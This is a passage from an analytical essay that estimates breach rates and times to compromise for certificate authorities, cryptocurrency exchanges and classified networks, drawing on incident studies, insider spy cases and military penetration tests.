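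An attacker who controls the registry can also defeat one extra safeguard. Since 2017, certificate authorities have had to check whether a domain's owner has restricted which authorities may issue certificates for it. Owners publish that restriction in the domain name system, where the attacker can change it.

### How public logs changed discovery

The DigiNotar breach came to light because Google had programmed Chrome to make an extra check on certificates for Google's own sites. The check did not protect other sites, such as those of banks. Engineers published a broader remedy, *certificate transparency*, in 2013. An authority sends each new certificate to public logs, and each log returns a signed timestamp that goes with the certificate. Browsers can refuse certificates without timestamps, and website owners can search the logs for certificates they did not request.

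Logs do not stop an authority from signing a false certificate. Serrano and colleagues point out that logs work after the fact and that an attacker may keep a certificate out of them. However, the main browsers reject certificates that lack a log's timestamp, so an attacker who wants a certificate to work in those browsers has to log it, where anybody can see it.

The logs also give investigators evidence that an intruder at the authority cannot erase. Fox-IT had to rely on records from servers that the intruder controlled, so it could never determine how many false certificates there were. In the eMudhra case, investigators could rule out attacks on users of four major browsers within days, although the keys had been exposed for a year and a half.

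Public certificate logs help expose unauthorized certificates only if someone reads them. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the certificate authority Fina CA issued 12 certificates for 1.1.1.1, an address belonging to the internet company Cloudflare, without Cloudflare's permission. Cloudflare learned of them around the start of September 2025 from outside reports, some of them on the certificate transparency mailing list, according to its *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025). Although Cloudflare runs public logs itself, it took about 18 months to learn of the first certificate. It found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates.

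Nobody could have found eMudhra's weak keys through the logs either, because nobody had logged a certificate signed with them. The flaw was visible in the intermediate certificates, which were public from the start. A check that takes less than a second would have found it at any point during the 535 days, but no one is known to have run one.

### What the incident counts contain

Serrano and colleagues reviewed more than 1,300 reports, most of them from Mozilla's bug tracker, and kept 379 incidents in which a certificate authority, partner or auditor was at fault. Apart from one case in 2001, the incidents run from 2008 to January 2019. Only 11 of them, or 2.9%, were hacks of an authority or of a company working under one. The most common type, with 146 incidents, was a certificate containing information that broke the industry's rules. Software bugs caused about a quarter of all incidents.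 In 52 cases, the authority knowingly broke a rule for business reasons or had issued certificates as a test.

*Introducing the WebPKI Observatory* presents a larger public database, drawn from the same bug tracker, of 1,690 compliance incidents from 2014 to 2025. Root programs found 52% of them, automated tools run by outsiders found 14%, and the authorities found 9%. That is a poor result for organizations with full access to their own systems, and it suggests that an authority's failure to report a problem is weak evidence that none exists. These percentages cover only rule-breaking, though, and authorities may be better or worse at noticing intruders.

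The Observatory also covers 16 cases in which root programs stopped trusting an authority. The median time from the first recorded incident to that decision was 3.2 years. This figure measures how long browser makers tolerated an authority that kept breaking rules, not the time to compromise. Failures to comply with the rules contributed to 14 of the 16 cases. Most browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar within about a week of the public disclosure.

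### Whether more reports mean worse security

Incident reports rose from 2 in 2013 to 135 in 2017. Serrano and colleagues saw this as a sign of chronic problems, since the number of authorities had not grown and their software ought to have matured. But the rise could reflect closer checking, because logs made certificates public in these years and free programs called linters could check them for errors automatically.

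The rise is largely concentrated in the errors that the new tools can find, as we would expect if better detection explains it. Certificates with faulty information accounted for at most two incidents a year before 2014 and for 63 in 2017. New rules also led to new kinds of violations. The requirement to check which authorities an owner had named took effect in 2017, and the data include 12 violations of it that year and none before. Hacks, by contrast, fell from nine in 2011 to none from 2012 to 2017, followed by one in 2018.

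Serrano and colleagues cite a direct measurement that points the same way. Kumar and others used a linter to check certificates in bulk and found that the share with errors had fallen sharply, although some small authorities still did badly. Reports were therefore rising while the average certificate was improving.

So the objection is right that more reports do not show that security got worse, but it does not establish that authorities became harder to hack. If an intruder steals a key and uses it against software that ignores the logs, a linter has nothing to find. The early record is unlikely to be complete either, because Serrano and colleagues found no incidents of any kind between 2002 and 2007. Even the cluster of hacks in 2011 may partly reflect closer scrutiny after Comodo and DigiNotar.

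### Hostile breaches per authority-year

The 11 hacks can serve as the count of breaches, but no one has published the number of authority-years to divide them by. Mozilla's root program had 57 authorities in February 2019. If it had also had 57 throughout the period since January 2008, the total would be about 632 authority-years and the rate 11/632, or 1.7% a year.

Both numbers are open to challenge. The count of 57 is a snapshot that omits authorities that had already closed or lost Mozilla's trust, such as DigiNotar. It also excludes subordinate authorities and resellers, although the 11 hacks include attacks on such companies. Serrano and colleagues trace their incidents to 142 organisations, including a few auditors. Using 142 instead of 57 lowers the rate to 0.7%. The true number of organisations is probably higher still, since the 142 excludes those with no recorded incident.

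The 11 hacks were not all serious breaches either. Only two of them, Comodo and DigiNotar, also appear in Serrano and colleagues' list of incidents in which an authority issued false certificates or could have done so. But their count of hacks omits a 2014 case in which false certificates for Google and Yahoo came from an Indian government body. The authority above that body said the body's issuing process had been compromised. Adding this case makes three serious breaches.

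| Breaches counted | Organisations counted | Authority-years | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 hacks | 57 in Mozilla's program | 632 | 1.7% |
| 11 hacks | 142 with a recorded incident | 1,574 | 0.7% |
| 3 serious breaches | 57 in Mozilla's program | 632 | 0.5% |
| 3 serious breaches | 142 with a recorded incident | 1,574 | 0.2% |

The estimates differ by a factor of about nine, even before allowing for chance. If the 11 hacks were independent, the first row would be compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 0.9% to 3.1% a year. But one hacker may have been behind four or five of them, so the real uncertainty is wider. Undiscovered breaches would raise every figure in the table.

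An average also obscures how much the risk varied from year to year. With 57 authorities, the nine hacks in 2011 give a breach rate of 16% for that year, and the other two give about 0.3% a year over the rest of the period. An authority's chance of a breach in a given year depended heavily on whether someone like the 2011 hacker was active.

A website's users are at risk if any trusted authority fails, so the total number of hacks matters more to them than the rate per authority. Eleven hacks in 11 years is about one a year. If hacks came at random at that rate, the chance of at least one in a given year would be about 63%. Counting only the three serious breaches, it would be about 24%. A single authority could therefore go decades without a serious breach even if there was one somewhere on the web every few years.

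## Target value and breach risk: cryptocurrency exchanges

The record is more complete for cryptocurrency exchanges than for certificate authorities. Researchers have listed the exchanges that kept their customers' coins safe as well as those that lost them, and have recorded when most of these exchanges started and stopped trading.

Thefts from exchanges are also large and hard to hide. Customers notice when they cannot withdraw their money, and outsiders can follow most coins on the public ledger, or *blockchain*. When thieves robbed Binance, the world's largest exchange, in October 2026, the analysis firm TRM Labs traced $6.36 billion in transfers across ten blockchains. According to EconoTimes' *Binance Probes Wider Breach After Estimated $6.3 Billion Theft* (2026), Binance had not yet established how the thieves got in. Smaller losses can stay secret for longer. The public did not learn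 of Bitcoin-24.com's October 2012 breach until March 2013.

### Counts of breached exchanges

*Beware the Middleman* (Moore and Christin, 2013) examined 40 Bitcoin exchanges, using trading records up to January 2013 and reports on Bitcoin forums. Nine exchanges had been breached, and 18 had closed, including five of the nine. The median lifetime was 381 days, but that figure includes exchanges that were still open, so it doesn't measure the typical time to closure or breach.

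In a larger study, *Revisiting the Risks of Bitcoin Currency Exchange Closure* (2018), Moore, Christin and Szurdi followed 80 exchanges to March 2015 and found that 38 had closed. They give the number breached as 25 in some places and 26 in others, and their table of individual exchanges has 26. They searched a large Bitcoin forum for each exchange's name with words such as "theft", "hack" and "scam", then checked the results by hand.

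Moore and colleagues defined a breach as an event in which users lost funds through the operators' negligence or misconduct. That covers theft by hackers or by the operators themselves, accidental data loss and confiscation by the authorities. They did not separate these causes because it is often unclear which one was responsible. The Polish exchange Bitomat.pl, for instance, reportedly lost about 17,000 bitcoins when someone restarted a server incorrectly. If so, no attacker gained anything, and the loss was not a serious breach in the sense used here.

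*Cryptocurrency Exchange Closure Revisited (Again)* (Mukherjee and Moore, 2022) covers 822 exchanges that operated between 2010 and 2022. Of these, 327 had closed, and 32 had a recorded breach by May 2021.

| Study | Exchanges | Closed | With a breach | Share with a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moore and Christin | 40 | 18 | 9 | 22.5% |
| Moore and colleagues | 80 | 38 | 25 or 26 | 31% or 32.5% |
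| Mukherjee and Moore | 822 | 327 | 32 | 3.9% |

Most of the exchanges in the first study also appear in the second, so the rows are not independent evidence.

### Why the share with a breach fell to 4%

Differences in method could account for much of the fall from about a third to 4%, though some exchanges may have become much safer.

Mukherjee and Moore combined lists of incidents from earlier research and kept the events labelled as breaches, rather than searching for each exchange by name. An obscure exchange therefore counts as having had no breach if earlier researchers never listed the theft. This method could miss far more breaches among 822 exchanges, many of them small, than among 80.

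The dates don't match either. The list of exchanges runs to the end of 2022, but the breach data stop in May 2021, so an exchange that opened in 2022 could not have a recorded breach. Mukherjee and Moore allowed for this by using only 645 exchanges when they tested whether breaches lead to closure. Dividing the 32 by 645 still gives only 5%, so the dates explain a small part of the gap.

The share of exchanges breached also doesn't account for how long each one was at risk. Mukherjee and Moore had no reliable starting date for 270 exchanges, so they used December 2016, when their main source, the website Cryptowisser, launched. Without better dates, the annual breach rate can't be calculated reliably. If the 645 exchanges had been in service for an average of two years by May 2021, the rate would be 32 breaches in 1,290 exchange-years, or 2.5% a year. If the average was four years, it would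 be about 1.2%.

Because the source list began only in 2016, it may also omit some of the worst cases. An exchange that collapsed after a theft in 2012 was less likely to be included than one that was still trading when the list began.

### Breaches per exchange-year

The 2018 study is the best basis for a rate because it records exposure as well as breaches. Moore and colleagues divided each exchange's history into quarters of a year. They had 547 exchange-quarters, and breaches occurred in 27 of them:

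547 exchange-quarters ÷ 4 = about 137 exchange-years

27 breaches ÷ 137 exchange-years = about 20% a year

If breaches occurred at a constant rate, an exchange would have about an 18% chance of at least one breach in a given year and would average about five years between breaches.

Several approximations go into this figure:

- An exchange that opened in the last week of a quarter counts as having been at risk for the whole quarter. Adding up the months between each exchange's first and last recorded trades gives about 122 exchange-years instead, and a rate of 22%.
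- Three exchanges had two breaches each. Only 24 of the 27 were first breaches, which would lower the rate to 17.5%. But a rate of first breaches should also leave out the time after each exchange's first breach, which would push it up again.
- One exchange, Crypto-Trade, suffered a breach after it had closed. The 27 do not include it.
- The study covers only exchanges that supplied trading data to one website, and only breaches that became public.
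- Accidents and frauds by operators are included. If they made up a third of the 27, the rate of hostile breaches would be about 13%.

Chance adds more uncertainty. If the breaches were independent, a count of 27 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 13% to 29% a year. The rate also changed during the study. Moore and colleagues estimated that the annual probability of a breach peaked at around 30% in late 2013 and early 2014.

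Even the bottom of that range is several times the highest estimate for certificate authorities, 1.7% a year. A thief can spend stolen coins directly, whereas a false certificate is useful only to someone who can intercept other people's traffic.

### Competing risks and survivorship

An exchange can close for other reasons without ever being breached. Once it has closed and returned or lost its coins, there is usually nothing left to steal. Statisticians call such a closure a *competing risk*, meaning an event that prevents the one under study.

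Of the 38 closures in the 2018 study, 28 came in a quarter without a breach. That is also about 20% a year, so an exchange was about as likely to close without a breach as to have one. If b is the breach rate and c is the rate of other closures, and both are constant, the share of exchanges that have had a breach by time t is

b/(b + c) × (1 − exp(−(b + c)t))

If exchanges suffer breaches at a rate of 0.2 a year and close for other reasons at the same rate, 43% will have had a breach within five years, and 50% over an unlimited period. If none closed for other reasons, the figures would be 63% and 100%. The defences are equally strong in both cases, so a low share of breached exchanges may only mean that most closed before thieves got to them. For a system whose owner intends to keep it running, the hazard rate, meaning the breach rate among exchanges still operating, is a better guide than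 the share breached.

The formula assumes that other closures are unrelated to the risk of a breach, which is doubtful. An owner who sees that an exchange is badly run may close it before thieves find out.

Breaches also cause some of the closures. Exchanges closed in 10 of the 27 quarters with a breach (37%) and in 28 of the 520 quarters without one (5%). After adjusting for trading volume and the passage of time, Moore and colleagues found that a breach multiplied the odds of closing in the same quarter by about 13, where odds are the probability of closing divided by the probability of staying open. Quarterly data cannot show whether the breach or the decision to close came first. A theft can bankrupt an exchange, but an operator who is about to shut down can take the coins and blame hackers.

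Mukherjee and Moore found a weaker link between breaches and closure in their later data. A breach roughly doubled the odds that an exchange had closed, but they found no clear effect on how long exchanges lasted. Perhaps later exchanges had more money to absorb a loss.

Closures after breaches make the surviving exchanges look safer than the whole group was. At the end of the 2018 study, 11 of the 42 exchanges still open (26%) had suffered a breach, compared with 15 of the 38 that had closed (39%). A survey of only the open exchanges would have missed 15 of the 26 breached exchanges.

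The same effect may explain an odd result in the 2013 study. Moore and Christin expected older exchanges to be more likely to have had a breach, since thieves had had more time to rob them. They instead estimated that the odds of having had one were about 10% lower for each extra month in service, although this could have been chance. More time in service can't undo a past breach, but if breaches often cause exchanges to close early, the exchanges that last a long time will tend to be those that were never breached.

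Some exchanges with no recorded breach in the 2018 study were breached later. Bitfinex had none when data collection ended in March 2015, but lost $68 million to hackers in August 2016.

### Trading volume and the risk of a breach

A bank robber would rather rob a large bank than a small one if both are equally hard to enter. Moore and Christin tested whether the same was true of exchanges, using daily trading volume as a rough measure of how much there was to steal. If p is the probability that an exchange has had a breach, the model they fitted is

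log(p/(1 − p)) = −4.304 + 0.514 × log₂(daily volume in bitcoins) − 0.104 × months in service

Each doubling of daily trading volume multiplies the odds of a breach by about 1.67. For an exchange that has operated for a year and trades 275 bitcoins a day, the log-odds of a breach are about −1.39, or a 20% probability. At 5,570 bitcoins a day, the probability is 70%.

The model is based on only nine breaches, and the multiplier could plausibly be anywhere from 1.18 to 2.85. Exchanges with higher volume were more likely to suffer a breach but less likely to go out of business, and customers could lose money either way.

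In the larger study, Moore and colleagues found no significant correlation between an exchange's trading volume in a quarter and whether it had a breach in that quarter. One possible reason is that news of a theft drives customers away, which lowers that quarter's volume. Another is that the wider definition of a breach included accidents, which don't depend on how much there is to steal. Large exchanges may also have attracted more attacks and stopped more of them. Or the link found in the smaller study, which was based on nine breaches, may have been a fluke.

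So the statistical evidence that richer exchanges have more breaches is weak. The evidence that a large prize attracts able and patient attackers comes mainly from individual cases, and the prizes have become far larger since these studies. All the bitcoins in existence were worth about $187 million in January 2013, according to Moore and Christin, and thieves have since taken more than 30 times that much from Binance alone.

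### Binance

Binance opened in July 2017 and went more than nine years without a theft on this scale. But in May 2019, hackers took about 7,000 bitcoins, then worth some $40 million, so the time to first serious breach was 22 months.

Whether a third incident counts as a breach of the exchange depends on where the system's boundary lies. In October 2022, a hacker drained roughly $100 million from BNB Chain, a blockchain that Forkast's *BNB Chain back online after devs deploy update to save funds* describes as operated by Binance. The blockchain was separate from the wallets in which the exchange held its customers' coins, so the theft arguably falls outside the exchange's record, although it is part of the company's history.

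The 2026 attack took five months. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, gives the main stages from Binance's incident report:

1. In June, an engineer on the team that ran Binance's wallets downloaded a developer tool that the attackers had tampered with. Binance detected the infection, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's passwords.
2. In September, the attackers approached a second engineer with a fake job offer. After several interviews, one of them a video call with a supposed chief executive, the engineer downloaded a coding test that contained malware.
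3. On 20 October, the attackers used that engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to gain control of the systems of two wallet developers.
4. On 29 October, they used stolen credentials to reach the service that approves transfers from Binance's wallets. Within four minutes they had emptied five wallets of one currency, and they then moved on to others.

Binance's defences worked in June, but by the time it replaced the computer, the attackers had learned the engineer's role and the names of colleagues, according to *Fake job interview opened the door to $6.34 billion Binance heist* (Markovic, 2026). The same engineer was one of the two whose systems they took over in October. This is *sustained adversarial pressure*, meaning repeated attempts over a long period by an opponent who learns from failure.

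Binance said it had stopped 57 other attempts by North Korean attackers during 2026 (Greig, 2026, *Binance CEO says 'months-long campaign' led to $6.3 billion theft*). Including the theft, that makes 58 attempts, of which the defences stopped about 98%. If each attempt had an independent 1-in-58 chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 58 attempts would be about 63%.

The potential return helps explain why attackers keep trying. Binance and its partners froze or intercepted about $2.85 billion of the $6.34 billion, which left the thieves with roughly $3.5 billion, or about $60 million for each of 58 attempts. An attacker who expected that return could justify spending months on one engineer. The estimate is rough because it comes from a year chosen for its enormous theft, but even a hundredth of that amount would fund many fake interviews.

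The attackers needed to prepare patiently and then steal quickly. Greig writes that Binance lost valuable time because it had to work out how to revoke their access while the theft was under way. Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published the next day, reported no evidence that the secret keys to its wallets had leaked. The thieves didn't need to steal the keys if they could get the approval service to use them, much as DigiNotar's intruder didn't need to steal a signing key.

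The attackers used one of Binance's own AI tools in the theft, but Roberts (2026), in *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack*, found no evidence that AI agents had directly carried out the attack. Roberts guesses from the attack's speed that the thieves used AI to improve their methods. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, a security expert treats the theft as a warning about workplace AI because Binance's own tools became part of the attack. The theft is not an example of the failure that AI control is meant to prevent, because the tool did not act against Binance on its own.

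### Bybit and the other large exchanges

In February 2025, attackers stole about $1.5 billion from Bybit. The exchange had opened in 2018 and had no known earlier large theft, so it had held for almost seven years. As in the Comodo breach, the attackers came in through a partner, breaking into a computer at the company that supplied Bybit's wallet software. Bybit's staff then approved what looked like a routine transfer. The break-in came 17 days before the theft, so the known preparation was much shorter than at Binance.

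The coins came from *cold storage*, meaning Bybit kept the keys offline. Exchanges use cold storage for most of their coins and keep only what they need for daily business in *hot wallets*, which are connected to the internet. Cold storage makes remote theft harder, but people still have to move the coins now and then, and attackers can wait until they do.

The FBI attributes both thefts to the same North Korean group, TraderTraitor. North Korea denies any part in the Binance theft. If the FBI is right, the two largest thefts in this comparison are not independent, and the danger to large exchanges depends heavily on one organisation's choices. The 2011 hacks of certificate authorities also seem to have been largely one person's work.

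Other large exchanges have run for longer without a known theft of comparable size.

| Exchange | In service since | Earlier thefts | Theft of more than $1 billion | Known preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binance | July 2017 | About $40 million in 2019 | October 2026, after 9.3 years | About 5 months |
| Bybit | 2018 | None known of great size | February 2025, after almost 7 years | 17 days |
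| Coinbase | 2012 | Not compared | None known in about 14 years | Does not apply |
| Kraken | 2013 | Not compared | None known in about 13 years | Does not apply |

Two thefts of more than $1 billion in about 45 exchange-years give these four exchanges a rate of about 4% a year. That is almost certainly too high for large exchanges in general, because Binance and Bybit were chosen for the table because they had been robbed. If the comparison group were 20 large exchanges averaging nine years each, the same two thefts would give a rate of about 1% a year. A reliable figure would require a complete list of large exchanges and a fixed threshold for the size of a theft. Binance's 2019 loss, for example, would count at a threshold of $10 million but not at $1 billion.

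Coinbase and Kraken are evidence that a rich target can hold for more than a decade, but their records don't show how much longer they will hold. Binance had gone nine years without a billion-dollar theft, and that record did not indicate that an attack was already under way in the summer of 2026.

### Whether the early exchanges were hardened

Many of the exchanges in the 2013 and 2018 studies were small start-ups, so their breaches may be poor evidence about hardened systems. A quarter of the exchanges in the 2013 study traded fewer than 25 bitcoins a day, then worth a few hundred dollars, so their owners had little reason to spend heavily on defence. In the 2018 study, Moore and colleagues could confirm security audits at only 13 exchanges, and programmes that pay outsiders to report flaws at only 12.

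If weak defences explain the 20% rate, exchanges that took more precautions should have done much better. The published table of exchanges allows a rough test because it records which ones advertised cold storage. Of the 31 that did, 8 were breached (26%), compared with 12 of the 31 that did not (39%). For the other 17, it could not be determined whether they advertised it. Both groups had about 53 exchange-years of service, so the rates are about 15% and 23% a year. The difference is in the expected direction, but with so few breaches it could easily be due to chance.

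Cold storage is an imperfect sign of a hardened system, because the data come largely from exchanges' claims on their websites and some exchanges may have adopted it only after a theft. Moore and colleagues looked more closely at two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. In 15 of the 20 cases where they could check the order of events, the exchange offered it before the breach. But two-factor authentication mainly protects customers' accounts, and does little to stop a thief who has broken into the exchange's own wallets. Moore and colleagues concluded that researchers need more direct measures of spending on security.

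Breaches also did not become rarer as the industry gained experience. Moore and colleagues found practically no correlation between the date and the chance of a breach over the five years covered by their 2018 study. Defences may have improved over that time, but there was also much more to steal.

The objection rules out 20% a year as the rate for hardened exchanges, because that figure covers a young industry with many poorly defended members and includes accidents and fraud. Yet large, well-funded exchanges have also been breached. Roberts calls crypto companies "typically excellent at security", and Binance stopped dozens of attacks before one succeeded. For large, well-funded exchanges, the hand-picked cases suggest a rate of a few per cent a year or less for thefts of more than $1 billion, and a higher rate for smaller thefts.

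More valuable targets tend to be better defended, because their owners spend more on protecting them. The breach rate among small exchanges can therefore overestimate or underestimate the risk to a large one, which has stronger defences but faces more capable attackers who are willing to keep trying for months.

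## Outsiders and insiders: classified networks

Government secrets attract attackers as patient as those who rob a rich exchange, but the public record of these breaches is much less complete, because a government may not notice that it has lost a secret or may not disclose the loss. The record also includes many insiders whose employers had given them access.

### Who can reach a classified network

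The US military's best-known classified networks are SIPRNet, which the Defense and State Departments use for secret material, and JWICS, which carries top-secret information. Such networks are typically *air-gapped*, or physically separate from the public internet (Nakashima, *Cyber-intruder sparks massive federal response*, 2011). But the gap may be incomplete in practice. Shachtman writes in *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack* (2010) that both networks have "only the thinnest of connections" to the internet.

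Information also has to move between networks at different levels of secrecy. People carry it on removable drives or send it through *cross-domain solutions*, hardware and software built for the purpose. DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent test office, reviewed these solutions in the 2023 fiscal year and decided they needed closer testing, according to its *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)*.

Users of a classified network must have a security clearance, which is granted after a background investigation, and are supposed to need the information for their work. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes for Congress. Its 2018 study, *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity*, gives the Defense Department's three categories of attacker. An insider has both permission to use a system and physical access to it. A "near-sider", such as a visitor touring a warship, has physical access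 but no permission. A remote user has neither permission nor physical access.

An outsider's time to compromise includes both getting in and reaching something secret, whereas an insider is already in. John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, enlisted in 1955 and began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in late 1967. The gap of about 12 years reflects how long he stayed loyal rather than how hard the secrets were to take, because once he changed his mind, he could take them during an ordinary working day.

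The risk that an insider will betray the network also grows with the number of users, and better barriers against the internet would not reduce it. Suppose each user has an independent 1-in-100,000 chance of betraying the network in any year. The chance that at least one does so is then about 1% a year with 1,000 users and 63% with 100,000.

### The infection of 2008

In October 2008, analysts at the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic spying service, noticed a program on SIPRNet that was trying to signal to its creator. The program, later called agent.btz, had also reached JWICS. It spread by copying itself between thumb drives and computers.

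William Lynn, then deputy defense secretary, gave an official account in *Foreign Affairs* in 2010. He wrote that the infection began when someone put an infected drive into a military laptop at a base in the Middle East, and that a foreign intelligence agency had planted the code. He called it the most significant breach ever of US military computers, according to the Pentagon news article *Lynn Outlines Cyber Threats, Defensive Measures* (Daniel, 2010).

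Some of the officers who had cleaned up the infection told Shachtman that they doubted the spy story. Agent.btz was a variant of a three-year-old worm that the security company Symantec had rated a very low risk. Lynn agreed that it was not a very capable threat, but said this supported his argument because it had still compromised the military's networks. Some former officials told Nakashima that Russian criminals might have written it to collect anything worth selling, while others had no doubt that it targeted the Defense Department.

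The dates of the response are much clearer than the date of entry. Investigators collected thousands of thumb drives but never found the one that started the infection, and they could not tell how long the program had been inside. It had appeared on another NATO country's military computers in June 2008, four months before the NSA discovered it. The NSA tested a way to shut the program down less than a day after briefing U.S. leaders, and new infections subsided in early 2009. Shachtman reports that removing the program took nearly 14 months. Nobody could say what share of the computers was infected without knowing how many were on the network. General Kevin Chilton, whose command helped defend the networks, said he asked for that number and could not get it for more than a month.

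This may not have been a serious breach by the definition used here. Officials told Nakashima that no evidence had emerged that agent.btz had reached its controllers or delivered secret documents to anyone. The separation from the internet didn't keep the program out, but it probably made it much harder for the program to send anything back.

Lynn later said of the period before 2008 that "we did not think our classified networks could be penetrated", according to CHDS, a US centre for homeland security education. His department was confident in a network that a fairly simple worm could enter, so official confidence is weak evidence that a network is safe.

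The infection is also hard to class as purely an outsider's or an insider's breach. According to Nakashima, the most likely explanation is that an American in Afghanistan used a thumb drive at an internet café and then in a classified machine. If so, an outsider's program got in because an authorised person made a mistake.

### Six insiders

The best-known insider cases have clearer dates because criminal investigators reconstructed them. In the table, each case runs from the first known misuse until the authorities arrested the person or learned of the loss.

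| Case | First known misuse | End | Length | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John Walker, US Navy | Late 1967 | May 1985 | More than 17 years | His former wife told the FBI |
| Robert Hanssen, FBI | 1979 | February 2001 | About 21 years, with breaks | A Russian source sold the FBI a file on him |
| Chelsea Manning, US Army | Early 2010 | May 2010 | A few months | An online acquaintance told the authorities |
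| Edward Snowden, NSA contractor | Summer 2012 | June 2013 | Just under a year | Newspapers published the secrets |
| "Vault 7", CIA | Spring 2016 | March 2017 | Almost a year | WikiLeaks published the secrets |
| Jack Teixeira, Air National Guard | Early 2022 | April 2023 | More than a year | Documents he had shared in an online chat group spread |

In all six cases, the decisive information came from a person or a publication, not from network monitoring software. Walker lost his own access when he retired from the Navy in 1976, but the breach continued because he kept supplying classified material through people he had recruited, including his son.

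The two spies who sold secrets went undetected far longer than the four people who leaked them. Giving documents to a newspaper or showing them to friends online creates evidence that others can see, whereas a spy and a foreign intelligence service both want to keep the theft quiet. The leakers' shorter times may therefore reflect what they did with the secrets more than how well anyone was watching.

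The CIA reached a similar conclusion about the theft of its hacking tools. Joshua Schulte, a CIA software engineer, took the tools, and WikiLeaks published them as "Vault 7". An internal task force reported in October 2017 that the CIA had not known of the theft until WikiLeaks announced it. The task force wrote that if the thief had given the tools to a foreign state and nobody had published them, the agency might still not have known. If it had not known, this breach would be missing from the table and the CIA's record would look better.

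Discovery can also be quick. In May 2025 the FBI arrested Nathan Laatsch, a computer specialist at the Defense Intelligence Agency, and prosecutors charged him with trying to pass secrets to a foreign government. The investigation had begun in March with a tip that someone had offered secrets to a friendly country. Laatsch worked in the division responsible for catching insiders, so he would have known unusually well how the agency looked for them.

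### Bunn and Sagan's ten lessons

Bunn and Sagan (2014), in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, drew lessons for nuclear sites from failures at spy agencies, armies, banks and other guarded organisations. There are ten:

1. Don't assume that betrayal happens only in other organisations. Two of the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi's own bodyguards killed her in 1984.
2. Don't expect background checks to solve the problem. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow, passed lie-detector tests, and criminals can coerce honest staff by threatening their families.
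3. Don't assume that colleagues will act on warning signs. In a study of computer sabotage by insiders, 97% of them had already worried a supervisor or co-worker.
4. Plan for insiders who work together. Conspiracies accounted for about 10% of the crimes in one database.
5. Don't rely on a single protective measure. In a study of 120 types of tamper-evident seal, researchers defeated every one, in about five minutes on average.
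6. Pay attention to culture and morale. In the sabotage study, 92% of the cases followed a setback at work, such as a dismissal or a dispute.
7. Remember that insiders may know the security measures and how to get round them.
8. Don't assume that staff follow the rules. Guards at nuclear sites in both the United States and Russia have slept on duty and switched off alarms that bothered them.
9. Include people who mean no harm. John Deutch, while director of the CIA, handled highly sensitive material on an insecure computer that was connected to the internet.
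10. Prepare to limit the damage as well as to prevent it.

Hanssen is their main example of the seventh lesson. He worked in FBI counterintelligence, which looks for spies, and could check whether his colleagues were investigating him, something an ordinary thief would have to guess. When he felt close to being caught, he changed how he dealt with his Russian contacts. His case doesn't settle whether an AI system would have similar advantages.

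A break-in at Y-12, a nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee, illustrates the fifth and eighth lessons. In 2012, three protesters, one of them an 82-year-old nun, got through four fences and reached the wall of a building that held weapons-grade uranium. Crossing the fences set off several alarms, but a new detection system had been producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the cameras for checking alarms had been broken for months. Guards inside the building heard hammering and assumed it was construction work. The plant's several layers of defence all depended on staff who had stopped taking alarms seriously.

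These lessons show how defences fail, but not how often. Bunn and Sagan chose their cases because something had gone wrong, and they describe serious insider problems as relatively rare. The 97% figure is also less useful than it looks, because it leaves out people who worried their colleagues but did no harm. Suppose one of 100,000 employees is a saboteur and 10% of the innocent ones also behave worryingly at some point. Managers who investigated every warning sign would have about 10,000 people to look into. Teixeira's superiors warned him at least twice in 2022 about how he handled classified information. Those warnings stand out in hindsight, but we would learn more from them if we knew how many other people had received similar ones.

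### Tests by friendly attackers

Tests avoid some of these problems because somebody knows when the attack began and records failed attempts. In June 1997 the US military held a surprise exercise called Eligible Receiver, in which NSA staff played foreign hackers and used tools that anyone could obtain. They broke into Defense Department networks within days.

Two decades later, GAO reviewed cybersecurity tests of weapon systems under development and found similar weaknesses. In one case, a two-person team took an hour to get into a weapon system and a day to gain full control of it. Nearly all the major weapon programmes that had operational tests between 2012 and 2017 had vulnerabilities that could stop the weapons from working as intended. Some systems did better than others, including one that kept out remote users satisfactorily but not insiders or near-siders.

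Detection was often poor as well. One team worked unnoticed for several weeks, and another went unnoticed even though it made no effort to hide. In a third test, a warning system correctly identified the attack, but its light was always red, so the operators had learned to ignore it. Repairs could be slow too. The developers of one system had fixed only one of 20 vulnerabilities from an earlier assessment.

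There are reasons not to read "one day" as the lifetime of a hardened system. GAO chose the case as an illustration and gave no average. The Defense Department had spent heavily on the weapons but until recently had not made their cybersecurity a priority, so some of them may not count as hardened in the sense used here. The tests also took place before the weapons entered service, which left time for repairs. Officials from some programmes complained that testers received more information and access than a real enemy would have. The testers and the NSA replied that this made up for limits on time and money that an enemy would not face.

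#### Two kinds of time

A test measures only the time the team spends attacking, not the calendar time that a breach history measures. A weapon system that two people can break into in a day could therefore go 20 years in service without a breach, if no capable enemy spends a day attacking it.

Most tests are also short, lasting between a few days and a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours with its system. If a team fails, the result shows only that the system can hold for longer than the test. Suppose a system takes a team an average of 40 working days to breach, at a constant hazard rate. In a test of ten working days, the team would have only a 22% chance of getting in. If it could work full time for a year, it would almost certainly succeed. One Defense Department test official told GAO that time to gain access was not a useful measure of security, because an enemy prepared to spend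 years on a target would hardly care whether a password took hours or days.

That goes a little too far. A patient enemy may not care whether an attack takes hours or days, but it does matter if the attack takes decades. Longer attacks also give defenders more chances to notice them.

#### What the Pentagon's test office has found

DOT&E's annual reports cover networks and commands already in operation as well as new weapons, and DOT&E does dozens of assessments each year. *Cyber Assessments* drew on nearly 40 assessments for the 2019 fiscal year, along with more than 60 tests of systems the military was buying. *Cyber Assessment Program* lists 45 assessments for 2021.

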